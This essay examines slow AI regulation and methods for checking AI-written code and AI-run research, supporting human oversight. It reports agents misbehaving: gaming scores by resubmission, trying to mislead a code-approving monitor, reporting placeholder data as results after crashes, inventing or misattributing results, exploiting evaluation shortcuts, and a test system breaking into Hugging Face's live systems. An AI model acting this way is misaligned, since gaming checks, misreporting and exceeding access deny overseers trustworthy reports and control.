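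The first period is harder to shorten. An EU law needs the agreement of the Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments, and a US bill must pass through committees with overlapping responsibilities. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes one example. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft on AI. A single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split the draft into eleven bills. Those assigned to the Science Committee cleared it over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full House. The provisions on catastrophic risk, introduced separately as the FRONTIER Act, were still waiting for a hearing in another committee. The draft also contained a three-year override of state laws on how developers build models, which attracted the most opposition.

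Obernolte, a Republican supporter of the legislation, called it "a frustratingly slow process". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the House then had one week left before a break that lasted until after the elections. The new majorities will not remove these obstacles. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, the president can veto them, and Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders oppose even a special committee on AI because they want to protect their own jurisdictions.

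Technical standards cause a further delay after a law has passed. The AI Act states in general terms that a high-risk system must be accurate, robust and open to human oversight. It leaves the details to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. No draft reached public consultation until the end of October 2025, when one on quality management did. That month CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, including small drafting groups and the option to skip a final vote, aiming to finish the main standards in late 2026. After the two bodies publish a standard, the presumption takes effect only once the Commission has accepted it and listed it in the EU's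 Official Journal.

The standards are late for several reasons. The Commission requested them before the Act was final, so the committees started work on requirements that later changed. They could not simply adopt existing international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own aims, whereas the Act covers the risks a product poses to other people's health, safety and rights. There was little established practice for testing for risks to fundamental rights. The drafters were mostly volunteers with other jobs, and they needed consensus among many national delegations and industries.

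The late standards explain much of the Omnibus delay, but they apply to high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted it in under a year with contributions from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties applied. Drafters can therefore produce detailed guidance fairly quickly when they do not need formal consensus, though consensus gives the companies and countries involved a reason to accept the result.

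The bodies that would have to check compliance with the rules have few staff. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator, reported more than 100 technical staff. These figures are not directly comparable, but both are small for the task. The AI Office also has to promote AI in Europe and coordinate the rest of the AI Act.

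The equivalent US centre began as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for national-security risks, but gives no staff numbers. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how recent changes of leadership and staff have affected the centre's capacity and independence.

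Jake Taylor, who helped set up the centre in 2023, writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that its evaluators needed to work alongside the developers but had neither the funding nor the access to do so. He compares this with chip manufacturing, where measuring a wafer after every step shows manufacturers which step went wrong while they can still correct it, but testing only the finished wafer shows just that it failed. He thinks most testing of frontier models happens only at the end. More staff would not be enough to change that without access to the development process.

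The remaining cause is that developers hold information regulators lack. A regulator cannot write a good rule about training-data filters if it does not know how companies build them, or enforce one if it cannot see the results. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where the EU was affected, and what they have changed since. It also wants information about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The Commission made these requests within four months of its enforcement powers taking effect, which is quick compared with the rest of the timetable. But in an open letter that Uuk summarises, three research and advocacy organisations complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results for itself.

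### The pacing problem and its critics

Scholars of technology law call this mismatch the "pacing problem". The term became established with *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert (2011). Marchant argues that many laws assume technology will stay much as it was when legislators wrote them, and that the institutions that could update those laws have become slower.

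In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a deeper difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industry and society depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Faster legislation would therefore not solve everything, since a legislature that acts sooner knows less. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much, and he recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could still correct at low cost after discovering a mistake.

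AI-designed models make late correction more expensive. If a developer uses a flawed model to filter data and run experiments for its successor, the flaw may affect several later models before a regulator learns of it. The developer might then have to retrain all of them.

Slow legislation does not by itself prove harm, partly because older laws already apply to AI. Fraud is still illegal when someone uses AI to commit it, and a company that makes false claims about a model's safety may break consumer law even without an AI statute. WilmerHale notes that state attorneys general were already enforcing consumer-protection and privacy laws against AI companies before the elections, and Texas's incoming attorney general has promised a 30-day audit of existing laws for gaps. Executive Order 14409 also relies on existing criminal law.

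These laws fit some cases better than others. US computer-intrusion law generally requires a person to have accessed a system intentionally, which is difficult to show if an agent broke in without instructions. Trahan, at least, seems to see a gap, since her draft CLAIM Act, as described in the National Law Review, would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. Liability also generally comes after the damage, and a victim has to prove what went wrong using records that the developer holds. If the harm is a contaminated data filter inside a research project, there may be no identifiable victim.

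Another objection is that early rules can target the wrong thing. Lyria Bennett Moses argues in *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013) that it is usually a mistake to regulate "technology" as such, and that legislators should ask which harms or legal uncertainties a change creates and whether existing rules deal with them. A statute that describes today's technology may cover too much or too little once the technology changes.

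The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and its provider then has extra duties. Legislators settled on this threshold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. Yet it scores about 150 on the capabilities index, level with GPT-5 and some 20 points above the best model available when the Act entered into force. The estimate is uncertain, and the true figure may be above the threshold. Even so, a model near the threshold can now do far more than legislators could have assumed when they set it. The Commission can correct for this by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or by changing the threshold, but only if it notices the problem and has staff who can make the case.

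Colorado shows the downside of acting early without such a mechanism. WilmerHale notes that in 2024 the state passed the first comprehensive state AI law, which would have required companies to assess the risk of discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and later repealed and replaced it. Companies that prepared for the original law wasted some of that work. Still, the threshold and the Colorado law both support rules that a government can revise, and legislators would not have learned which number to choose by waiting.

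Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason for patience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which depends on how fast people and organisations change. They think this spread takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so society has time to observe problems and adapt. A hospital, for example, does not replace its diagnostic procedures each time a model tops the capabilities index. On this view, counting thirteen records in two years greatly overstates how far the law has fallen behind, because most of those models had little time to change anything outside the technology industry.

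This argument works well for hospitals, partly because they already have strict rules. Some of the slowness that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from existing regulation of medicines, aircraft and finance, so that slowness is not evidence that regulation is unnecessary. The argument also applies less to AI development itself, because a company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day training ends, without having to persuade outside customers and usually without needing a regulator's approval. The rapid growth in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads shows how quickly a company can adopt its own models.

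Models in internal use can also harm outsiders. Taylor describes a case from July 2026 in which a system using OpenAI's models found a security flaw during a test of its hacking ability. The system used the flaw to get into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had found and stopped the break-in by the time OpenAI traced it to its own test, five days later. Slower adoption by customers would not have prevented this harm, because it came from testing.

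It is less clear that a faster law would have prevented it. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for eleven, although the Commission's enforcement powers would not begin for another three weeks. The AI Act also generally excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so enforcing it a year earlier might not have covered this test. A rule that applied from the start of internal use might have. Measuring the delay for such a rule would require the date staff first used each model, which Epoch AI's table of releases does not include.

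## Checking AI-written code and AI-run experiments

Company policies and regulations ultimately depend on somebody examining a particular piece of work. A useful unit to examine is a contribution, meaning a piece of research or engineering that changes a model, or what its developer believes about it, and for which someone is accountable. One contribution may include several code changes, the experiments behind them and a written conclusion.

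Suppose an engineer asks a group of agents for a filter that removes low-quality pages and leaked test questions from the training data. The agents design it, write the code, and train small models on filtered and unfiltered data. In their report, they claim that the filter raises the average test score from 61.2 to 63.0 and lets no test questions through. The developer wants to use the filter in its next large training run, so someone has to decide whether it is good enough.

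### The record of the work

The checker starts with the record, because some errors leave no trace in the finished code or report. The record should contain:

1. the engineer's request in its original wording, with any later instructions;
2. every change to code, data and test settings, labelled with the person or agent who made it;
3. every run with its settings and result, including the runs the agents discarded and their reasons;
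4. the name of the person who approved the contribution, the exact version they approved, and what they looked at.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much such a record helps. A language model judged whether work by two open-source systems that carry out research and write papers automatically contained a methodological fault. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites later figures from Luo and colleagues of 53.7% and 81.5%, so nearly one verdict in five was wrong even with the logs and code. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) explains why the paper alone reveals so little. A reviewer with only the paper could not tell if a system had invented all the experiments that test its method's components.

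A record is more useful if the agents cannot rewrite it after seeing the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, made their agents describe each method in a short paper before training began. The system froze this text and posted it word for word with the result. The evaluator scored only the exact code that the monitor had read and approved, so any edit required a new approval. The agents in the filter example could likewise state in advance how many filters they will compare and which tests will decide between them.

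### The code

Instead of reading every line, a checker can usually make better use of the time by concentrating on the parts of the code that the claim depends on: the function that decides which pages to remove, the code that separates training data from test data, and the scoring. The checker also compares these parts with the report. Luo and colleagues found that both systems sometimes invented their own datasets or used only part of the data they had received, without saying so in the paper.

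The planted questions should include exact copies of test questions, copies with altered punctuation, and reworded versions, along with harmless pages that resemble them. If, for example, 140 of 1,000 reworded questions get through, the claim that no test questions get through is false, even if the agents' own tests all passed because they contained only exact copies.

Even if none of *n* planted questions survives the filter, the checker can only be about 95% confident that the true survival rate is below 3/*n*. A test of a thousand questions with no survivors therefore only supports a claim that the rate is below three in a thousand. To show that a filter meets a standard of one in ten thousand, the checker would need about 30,000 planted questions with no survivors, and those questions would have to resemble the ones that occur in real data.

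### The experiment

The gain of 1.8 points needs a different check. Training involves random choices determined by a starting number called a seed, so running the same code with different seeds produces different scores. Suppose the standard deviation between such runs is 0.8 points, and the record shows that the agents tried 20 filters and reported the best. Even if none of the filters had any effect, the best would on average score about 1.5 points above the true average, so most of the claimed gain could be luck.

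To find out, the checker trains new models with and without the chosen filter, using fresh seeds. The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16 × (*s*/*d*)²

runs, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. Here a one-point gain requires about 10 runs with the filter and 10 without, while a half-point gain requires about 41 of each. These numbers are realistic. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, calculates that detecting one model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and that telling the agents apart on one model takes between 39 and 113. No developer can repeat its largest training runs that often, so it has to test on small models and accept some doubt about whether the result carries over. *The Resolution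 Hypothesis* (2026) recommends publishing the measurement noise and the variation between runs alongside each score, which would at least let readers do this calculation themselves.

Agents often skip this step. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of agents that were trying to train a small language model faster or improve a chip design. Of the experiments that the agents interpreted as improvements, only 16% in the language model task and 29% in the chip design task beat the best result so far. Yet later experiments built on 91% and 52% of these supposed improvements, respectively. A false gain can therefore become the basis for a series of later experiments if nobody re-runs the original one.

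If the agents have tuned the filter to particular test questions, new seeds do not help, and the checker needs held-out data, which the agents have never seen or used to choose between versions. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, improvements that agents had tuned on one year's data shrank by two thirds on data from a later year. Each choice based on held-out data makes it part of the selection, and so a less independent test. Chen and colleagues used a hidden benchmark to decide which methods to examine further, so for those methods they treated only a later set of simulated conversations as the final test.

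Even a real gain may have a different cause from the one reported. If the agents also changed the learning rate, the filter might have contributed nothing. *Auto Research for Materials* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a final score does not show which parts of an agent's pipeline worked. To find the cause, the checker can remove one change at a time and re-run the comparison.

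### The analysis and the written claim

The last step is to trace each number in the report to the run that produced it. The score of 63.0 might be the best of several runs and the 61.2 an average, or the two might come from different test sets. In either case, the comparison would be wrong even though both numbers appear in the logs.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had people label 256 numerical claims from papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. A simple search for the number in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed values.

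They therefore built a checker that also uses the context. It takes a number from the paper, finds every matching value in the result files, and compares the words around the number with the labels in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers. It certifies the claim only if the real number fits its context well and better than all ten decoys. In one paper, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the agent's files, but the checker did not certify it because the entry closest to the context was a configuration setting, not a result.

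Human annotators agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certifications. However, the program certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of those it left uncertified were also correct. A failed match is a reason for a person to check the claim, not evidence of misconduct. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the valid claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

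### Kinds of error

Errors in AI-run work fall into six broad types, which need different checks.

| Error | Example in the filter | How it shows | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code defect | The filter misses questions with altered punctuation | Planted questions survive | Tests with known contents, then reading the code |
| Leaked test data | The agents used the test questions to decide which pages to keep | The gain disappears on new questions | Held-out data; a search for overlap |
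| Selective reporting | The agents tried 20 filters and reported one | The logs contain more runs than the report; the gain shrinks on repetition | Comparing the report with the full list of runs; new seeds |
| Tests satisfied without solving the task | The agents made the model trained on filtered data larger | The score rises for a reason unrelated to the filter | Comparing all settings; removing one change at a time |
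| Misreported result | The 63.0 comes from another experiment | The number does not match the run it describes | Tracing numbers to result files |
| Wrong specification | The request mentioned only English tests, so the filter removes good pages in other languages | Every check passes, but the model gets worse at something nobody measured | An expert who did not write the request reads a sample of removed pages |

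The types can overlap. Luo and colleagues found no sign that their two systems trained on test data, but both systems used test scores to decide which experiments to report, which is selective reporting and also leaks information from the test. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a study by Owen (2026) in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow.

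The shortcut in the fourth row also occurs in practice. *MLS-Bench* (2026) found that agents without a limit on model size could raise their scores by enlarging the model instead of improving the method. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), 16 of 252 solutions by research agents exploited shortcuts in the evaluation, and only three contained a new approach. When an agent departs from standard techniques and gets a surprisingly good score, a checker should suspect a shortcut first.

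### How often AI-run research goes wrong

Published error rates range from about 2% to more than 80%, largely because the studies count different things. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent figure in *Into the Unknown*. They asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to 15 of the scientists' own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents then each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done, did not match their own code, or reported numbers that contradicted the logs. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions.

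The check was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single item. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on only 4 of the 15 papers, although it met 90% of the integrity criteria on average. The result also depends on the judge, which was GPT-6 Astra. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers in a somewhat different set-up, twice as many passed, but the three groups of agents (OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight) stayed in the same order. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic did better than older ones. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed on none.

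Other studies measured narrower problems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an evaluation of an earlier system by Beel and colleagues (2025), in which five of twelve experiments failed to run properly and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. It also reports that 34.2% of 231 runs in *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) failed or produced flawed outputs. That benchmark deliberately pressures agents to finish a task they cannot complete honestly, so the rate does not apply to ordinary work. But similar situations do occur, and *SciIntegrity-Bench* cites log analyses in which agents generated placeholder data after their experiments crashed, then reported the results as if the analysis had succeeded. For the filter, the checker should therefore look for crashed runs and find out what the agents did next.

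### Research with and without a score

Re-running code cannot show whether an experiment was worth doing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, assessed this with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips for experiments and full internet access, but could not see the original paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

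Reviewers rejected both of the AI agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. But they abandoned promising ideas after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and then presented the weak negative results as findings. One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. After a few signals failed, the agent concluded that no usable signal existed inside the model, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Re-running the code would have reproduced the numbers without revealing that they were too weak to support the conclusions.

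The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Checking worked better on simple facts. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented a result. The coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five.

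Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the core team, by their own disclosure, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw mostly the same failures. The rejections illustrate a kind of error that a checker can find only by judging the reasoning, but they do not establish what current agents can do, because newer models have since overtaken both models tested.

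Agents do much better when a score defines success. Chen and colleagues had groups of agents, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. On a hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. Experienced researchers had also submitted ideas for seven of the behaviours, and on these the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

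The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it in the same way as choosing the best of 20 filters. The benchmarks also measure only part of each behaviour.

The checks in this experiment are as useful to others as its results. One automated monitor read each method's code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data, and another compared the code with the written description. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden data. Afterwards, a further monitor searched the logs of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated the benchmark, and eight involved attempts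 to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky resubmission. The true rate may be higher, because the monitor used the same model as the agents and could share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

The contrast between these two studies supports the argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that important parts of safety research have no reliable measure of success, and that both people and agents may overlook systematic errors in them. A developer could then be confident in a wrong safety result even if no agent had tried to sabotage it. A checker should ask early whether anything other than someone's judgement could show that a contribution has failed. If nothing could,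 the checker should give much less weight to passing tests and reproducible numbers.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Hours or days of an expert's time | Whether the approach makes sense and fits the request | Subtle defects, and anything missing from the record |
| Automated tests | Someone has to design them, but repeating them is cheap | How the code behaves in the chosen cases | Cases nobody thought of |
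| Independent replication | Computing for repeated runs, and often days of work | Whether the result survives new seeds, data or code | A mistaken question or measure that both teams share |
| Formal proof | Usually high, and it needs an exact mathematical statement | That the statement holds in every case, given its assumptions | Whether it is the right statement |

Replication can mean rerunning the agents' code or writing a new filter from the description. Rerunning the code is fairly cheap and exposes lucky seeds and invented numbers, but it repeats any defect in the code. Writing a new filter costs more but can expose such defects. Human attention is expensive in either case. Chen and colleagues paid $150 an hour for a researcher and roughly $4 an hour for the model behind each agent, excluding the chips for training. A sensible developer would run automated tests on everything, repeat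 the experiments behind any contribution that affects the next model, and reserve expert reading for the request, the reasoning and the surprising results. The number of changes per reviewer limits how much experts can read.

### What a formal proof settles

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten AI-generated results on long-standing open problems. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small, fixed program checks that every step follows from earlier steps and stated assumptions. An author can mark an unproved step with "sorry".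 Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI published the Lean files with a 249-page manuscript, and that the files contained no steps marked this way.

This form of checking is unusually strong because nobody has to trust the author. The same model found the argument and formalised it, but the Lean checker would reject an invalid step from anyone. A person still has to read the definitions, the assumptions and the final statement. If a definition accidentally excluded the difficult cases, the proof would be valid but would not solve the original problem. This is the "wrong specification" error again, but a person has much less text to check for it than the full manuscript.

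Results without a formal version take longer to settle. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems in specialised fields, and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. One false step can invalidate a long proof, and fluent writing can make that step hard to spot. Until specialists have worked through such a proof, others can use it as a promising lead but shouldn't rely on it.

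Selective reporting is also a problem, even when the results are proved. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent a similar amount on without solving them. The ten theorems are true however many other attempts failed, but nobody can work out the model's success rate from them. Selective reporting is a worse problem for the data filter, because the hidden failures cast doubt on the reported gain itself.

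Most claims about a model's behaviour cannot take this form. An engineer could prove that the filter never passes a page that shares thirteen consecutive words with a listed test question, but nobody can yet prove that it never passes a page that gives away an answer, because "gives away" has no exact definition that covers every paraphrase. The claim that a model does not deceive its users has the same problem, and it also covers an enormous range of possible conversations. The model consists of billions of numbers produced by training, with no written design from which to derive its behaviour. Whether the filter raises scores depends on the outcome of training, so finding out requires experiments. The evidence for all these claims is therefore statistical, and some defects will get through.

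### Measuring the catch rate afterwards

If a developer makes *N* changes, a share *d* of them are defective and its checks catch a share *r* of the defects, then the number that get through is

*N* × *d* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose 1% of 10,000 code changes are defective and reviewers catch 80% of the defects, so 20 remain. If output doubles to 20,000 changes and reviewers, being busier, catch only 60%, then 80 remain. The number of missed defects quadruples because both the number of defects and the share that reviewers miss have doubled. To get back to 20, the developer would have to catch 90% of defects or reduce the share of defective changes from 1% to 0.25%.

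The developer cannot see this from its review statistics. Reviewers find 80 defects in the first case and 120 in the second, so checking appears to have improved. The catch rate also depends on the defects reviewers missed, and the developer has to go back and look for those.

Chan and colleagues propose counting defects through what they call oversight effectiveness retrospectives, or defect retrospectives. The outputs examined can be random samples of code changes, analyses of experiments, or logs of how an agent monitored a training run. For each output, the company records the depth of any human review, how much AI helped, what defects were found, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, before use, or after use. It then reports the share of outputs with defects and the time until discovery, separately for each level of severity.

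A retrospective on the 20,000 changes could work as follows:

1. Six months after approval, draw a random sample of 2,000 accepted changes.
2. Have reviewers who took no part in the original work examine them thoroughly, without seeing the earlier verdicts.
3. Scale up the result. If they find 8 defects, about 80 probably remain among all 20,000.
4. Divide the defects caught originally by the estimated total: 120 / (120 + 80) = 60%.

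This estimate is rough because the second reviewers found only 8 defects in the sample. The total number of missed defects could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 158, which would put the catch rate between 77% and 43%. The second reviewers also miss defects. If they find only 80% of them, the sample actually contains 10, and the original catch rate was about 55%. The developer can measure the second reviewers' catch rate by planting known defects in their sample. It can also sample changes to training data and scoring code at a higher rate than other changes, because defects there do the most damage, as long as it weights the results to correct for the different rates.

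A defect in last month's work has had less time to surface than one from last year, so recent work looks better in a list of known defects. Comparing groups of changes fairly means examining each group at the same age. Starting from past incidents, as Anthropic did when it assessed its automated reviewer, is also not enough, because that method covers only defects that caused a noticeable failure.

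Labelling AI-generated work is harder when people and agents write parts of the same output. Chan and colleagues cite a labelling standard for code that the software company Cursor has proposed. Staff can usually agree on what counts as a defect in code, but experts may disagree about whether an analysis is flawed, and its faults may emerge only years later. If companies define defects or reviews differently, their figures won't be comparable. A company that keeps its definitions fixed can still learn whether its own catch rate is falling.

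## Dividing the checking between people and AI systems

A developer whose experts cannot read everything has to decide which checks people will do and which AI systems will do. People can check every change or only a random sample. An AI system can check everything and pass only what it flags to people, or AI systems can do all the checking without people.

The table compares these arrangements for 10,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. All the rates are invented. A human review takes half an hour and catches 80% of faults, while the AI checker catches 70% but flags 5% of the sound changes.

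| Arrangement | Human reviews | Human hours | Faults caught | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check everything | 10,000 | 5,000 | 80 | 20 |
| People check a random tenth | 1,000 | 500 | 8 | 92 |
| AI checks everything, people check what it flags | 565 | about 280 | 56 | 44 |
| AI checks alone, and the developer rejects whatever it flags | 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 |

In this example, having people review the AI checker's flags lets more faults through, because they wrongly clear 14 of the 70 faulty changes it flagged. Without that review, the developer rejects 495 sound changes. Only about one flag in eight is a real fault, so reviewers may also get used to dismissing flags. How the arrangements rank depends on how reliably people and the AI catch faults. If reviewers are overworked and catch only 60% of faults, 40 get through when people check everything, which is more than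 when AI checks alone.

Full human review also helps staff get to know the code, a benefit missing from the table. Bodkin and colleagues cite a study by Bacchelli and Bird (2013) in which reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change they were reviewing. Random samples catch few faults, but they show how many are getting past the other checks, so they are worth adding to any other arrangement.

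Developers are moving towards having people check only the exceptions. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described stages of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third, where AI systems review the work and people step in by exception. At the fourth stage, which he said Anthropic was pushing towards, Claude starts most of the agents itself. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither stage checks whether people understand the work. At Anthropic, only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that monitoring flagged in August reached a person. Someone would have to read a random sample of the other flagged transcripts to know whether the automatic sorting was right.

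A commentary in the National Law Review suggests matching oversight to a system's autonomy. A model that drafts emails would need little oversight, while one that can modify its own code would need close, documented supervision. The company would write down in advance when a person should review a system's activity and who would do it.

The case for letting AI check alone resembles the case for trusting a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. Chan and colleagues observe that programmers write more complex software because they no longer work in machine instructions, and that the software still behaves roughly as they intended. They add that compiler bugs are rare but can cause subtle problems. The analogy is weaker for agents because a compiler translates exact text by fixed rules, while an agent has to guess what a loosely worded request leaves out.

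Some researchers nevertheless aim for fully automated AI research. Bodkin and colleagues mention a research agenda by Lu and colleagues (2026) and a start-up called Recursive. Both groups acknowledge that safety is an unsolved problem. Bodkin and colleagues want people to stay involved until a developer has a strong safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They also regard approval as meaningless if the person giving it does not understand the work.

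### How delegation affects understanding

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make it harder to oversee, because people lose skills they no longer practise and then lack them when the automation fails.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a related effect on 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half had access to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could supply complete, correct code. Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

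The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives 17%. If AI had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in about one experiment in a hundred. The AI group was not significantly faster. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, which test a skill people need to check AI-written code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by resolving those errors themselves.

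The way people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who had it write all the code finished fastest and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and scored 65%, while two who generated code and then asked questions about it scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, so it is weak evidence about what experts lose over months of delegating.

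Other experiments have found conflicting overall effects of AI help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains concentrated among people who asked it to explain concepts. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Both results fit the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. A developer could therefore ask its engineers to question agents about their work before accepting it, although nobody has shown that this would preserve enough understanding for oversight.

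*Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns, however, that people given too much explanation may stop trying to understand a system and instead follow its advice blindly.

Good work done with AI is also weak evidence that the person understands the work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles did better while using AI than they did afterwards without it. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. To find out what an engineer understands, a checker therefore has to question the engineer directly, without AI.

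### A minimum level of understanding

*Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum that people must meet for their oversight to count, called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person above the threshold can do three things:

- test an AI system's output instead of judging whether it sounds plausible;
- reconstruct the reasoning behind the output under time pressure;
- recognise when the work should stop or go to someone else.

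Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one of these cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, an engineer responsible for the data filter might know exactly how it matches text but not recognise that a sudden jump in test scores is a reason to halt the training run.

People can meet the threshold without being able to do all the work by hand. A software engineer needs to know what the code assumes and how it can fail, but not its exact syntax. Lin and colleagues suggest testing this without AI help, for example by planting a bug for the engineer to diagnose or asking the engineer to trace the cause of a past incident. An engineer who can only hand the problem back to an AI system is below the threshold. The company should then redesign the work, narrow the engineer's role or give the responsibility to someone else.

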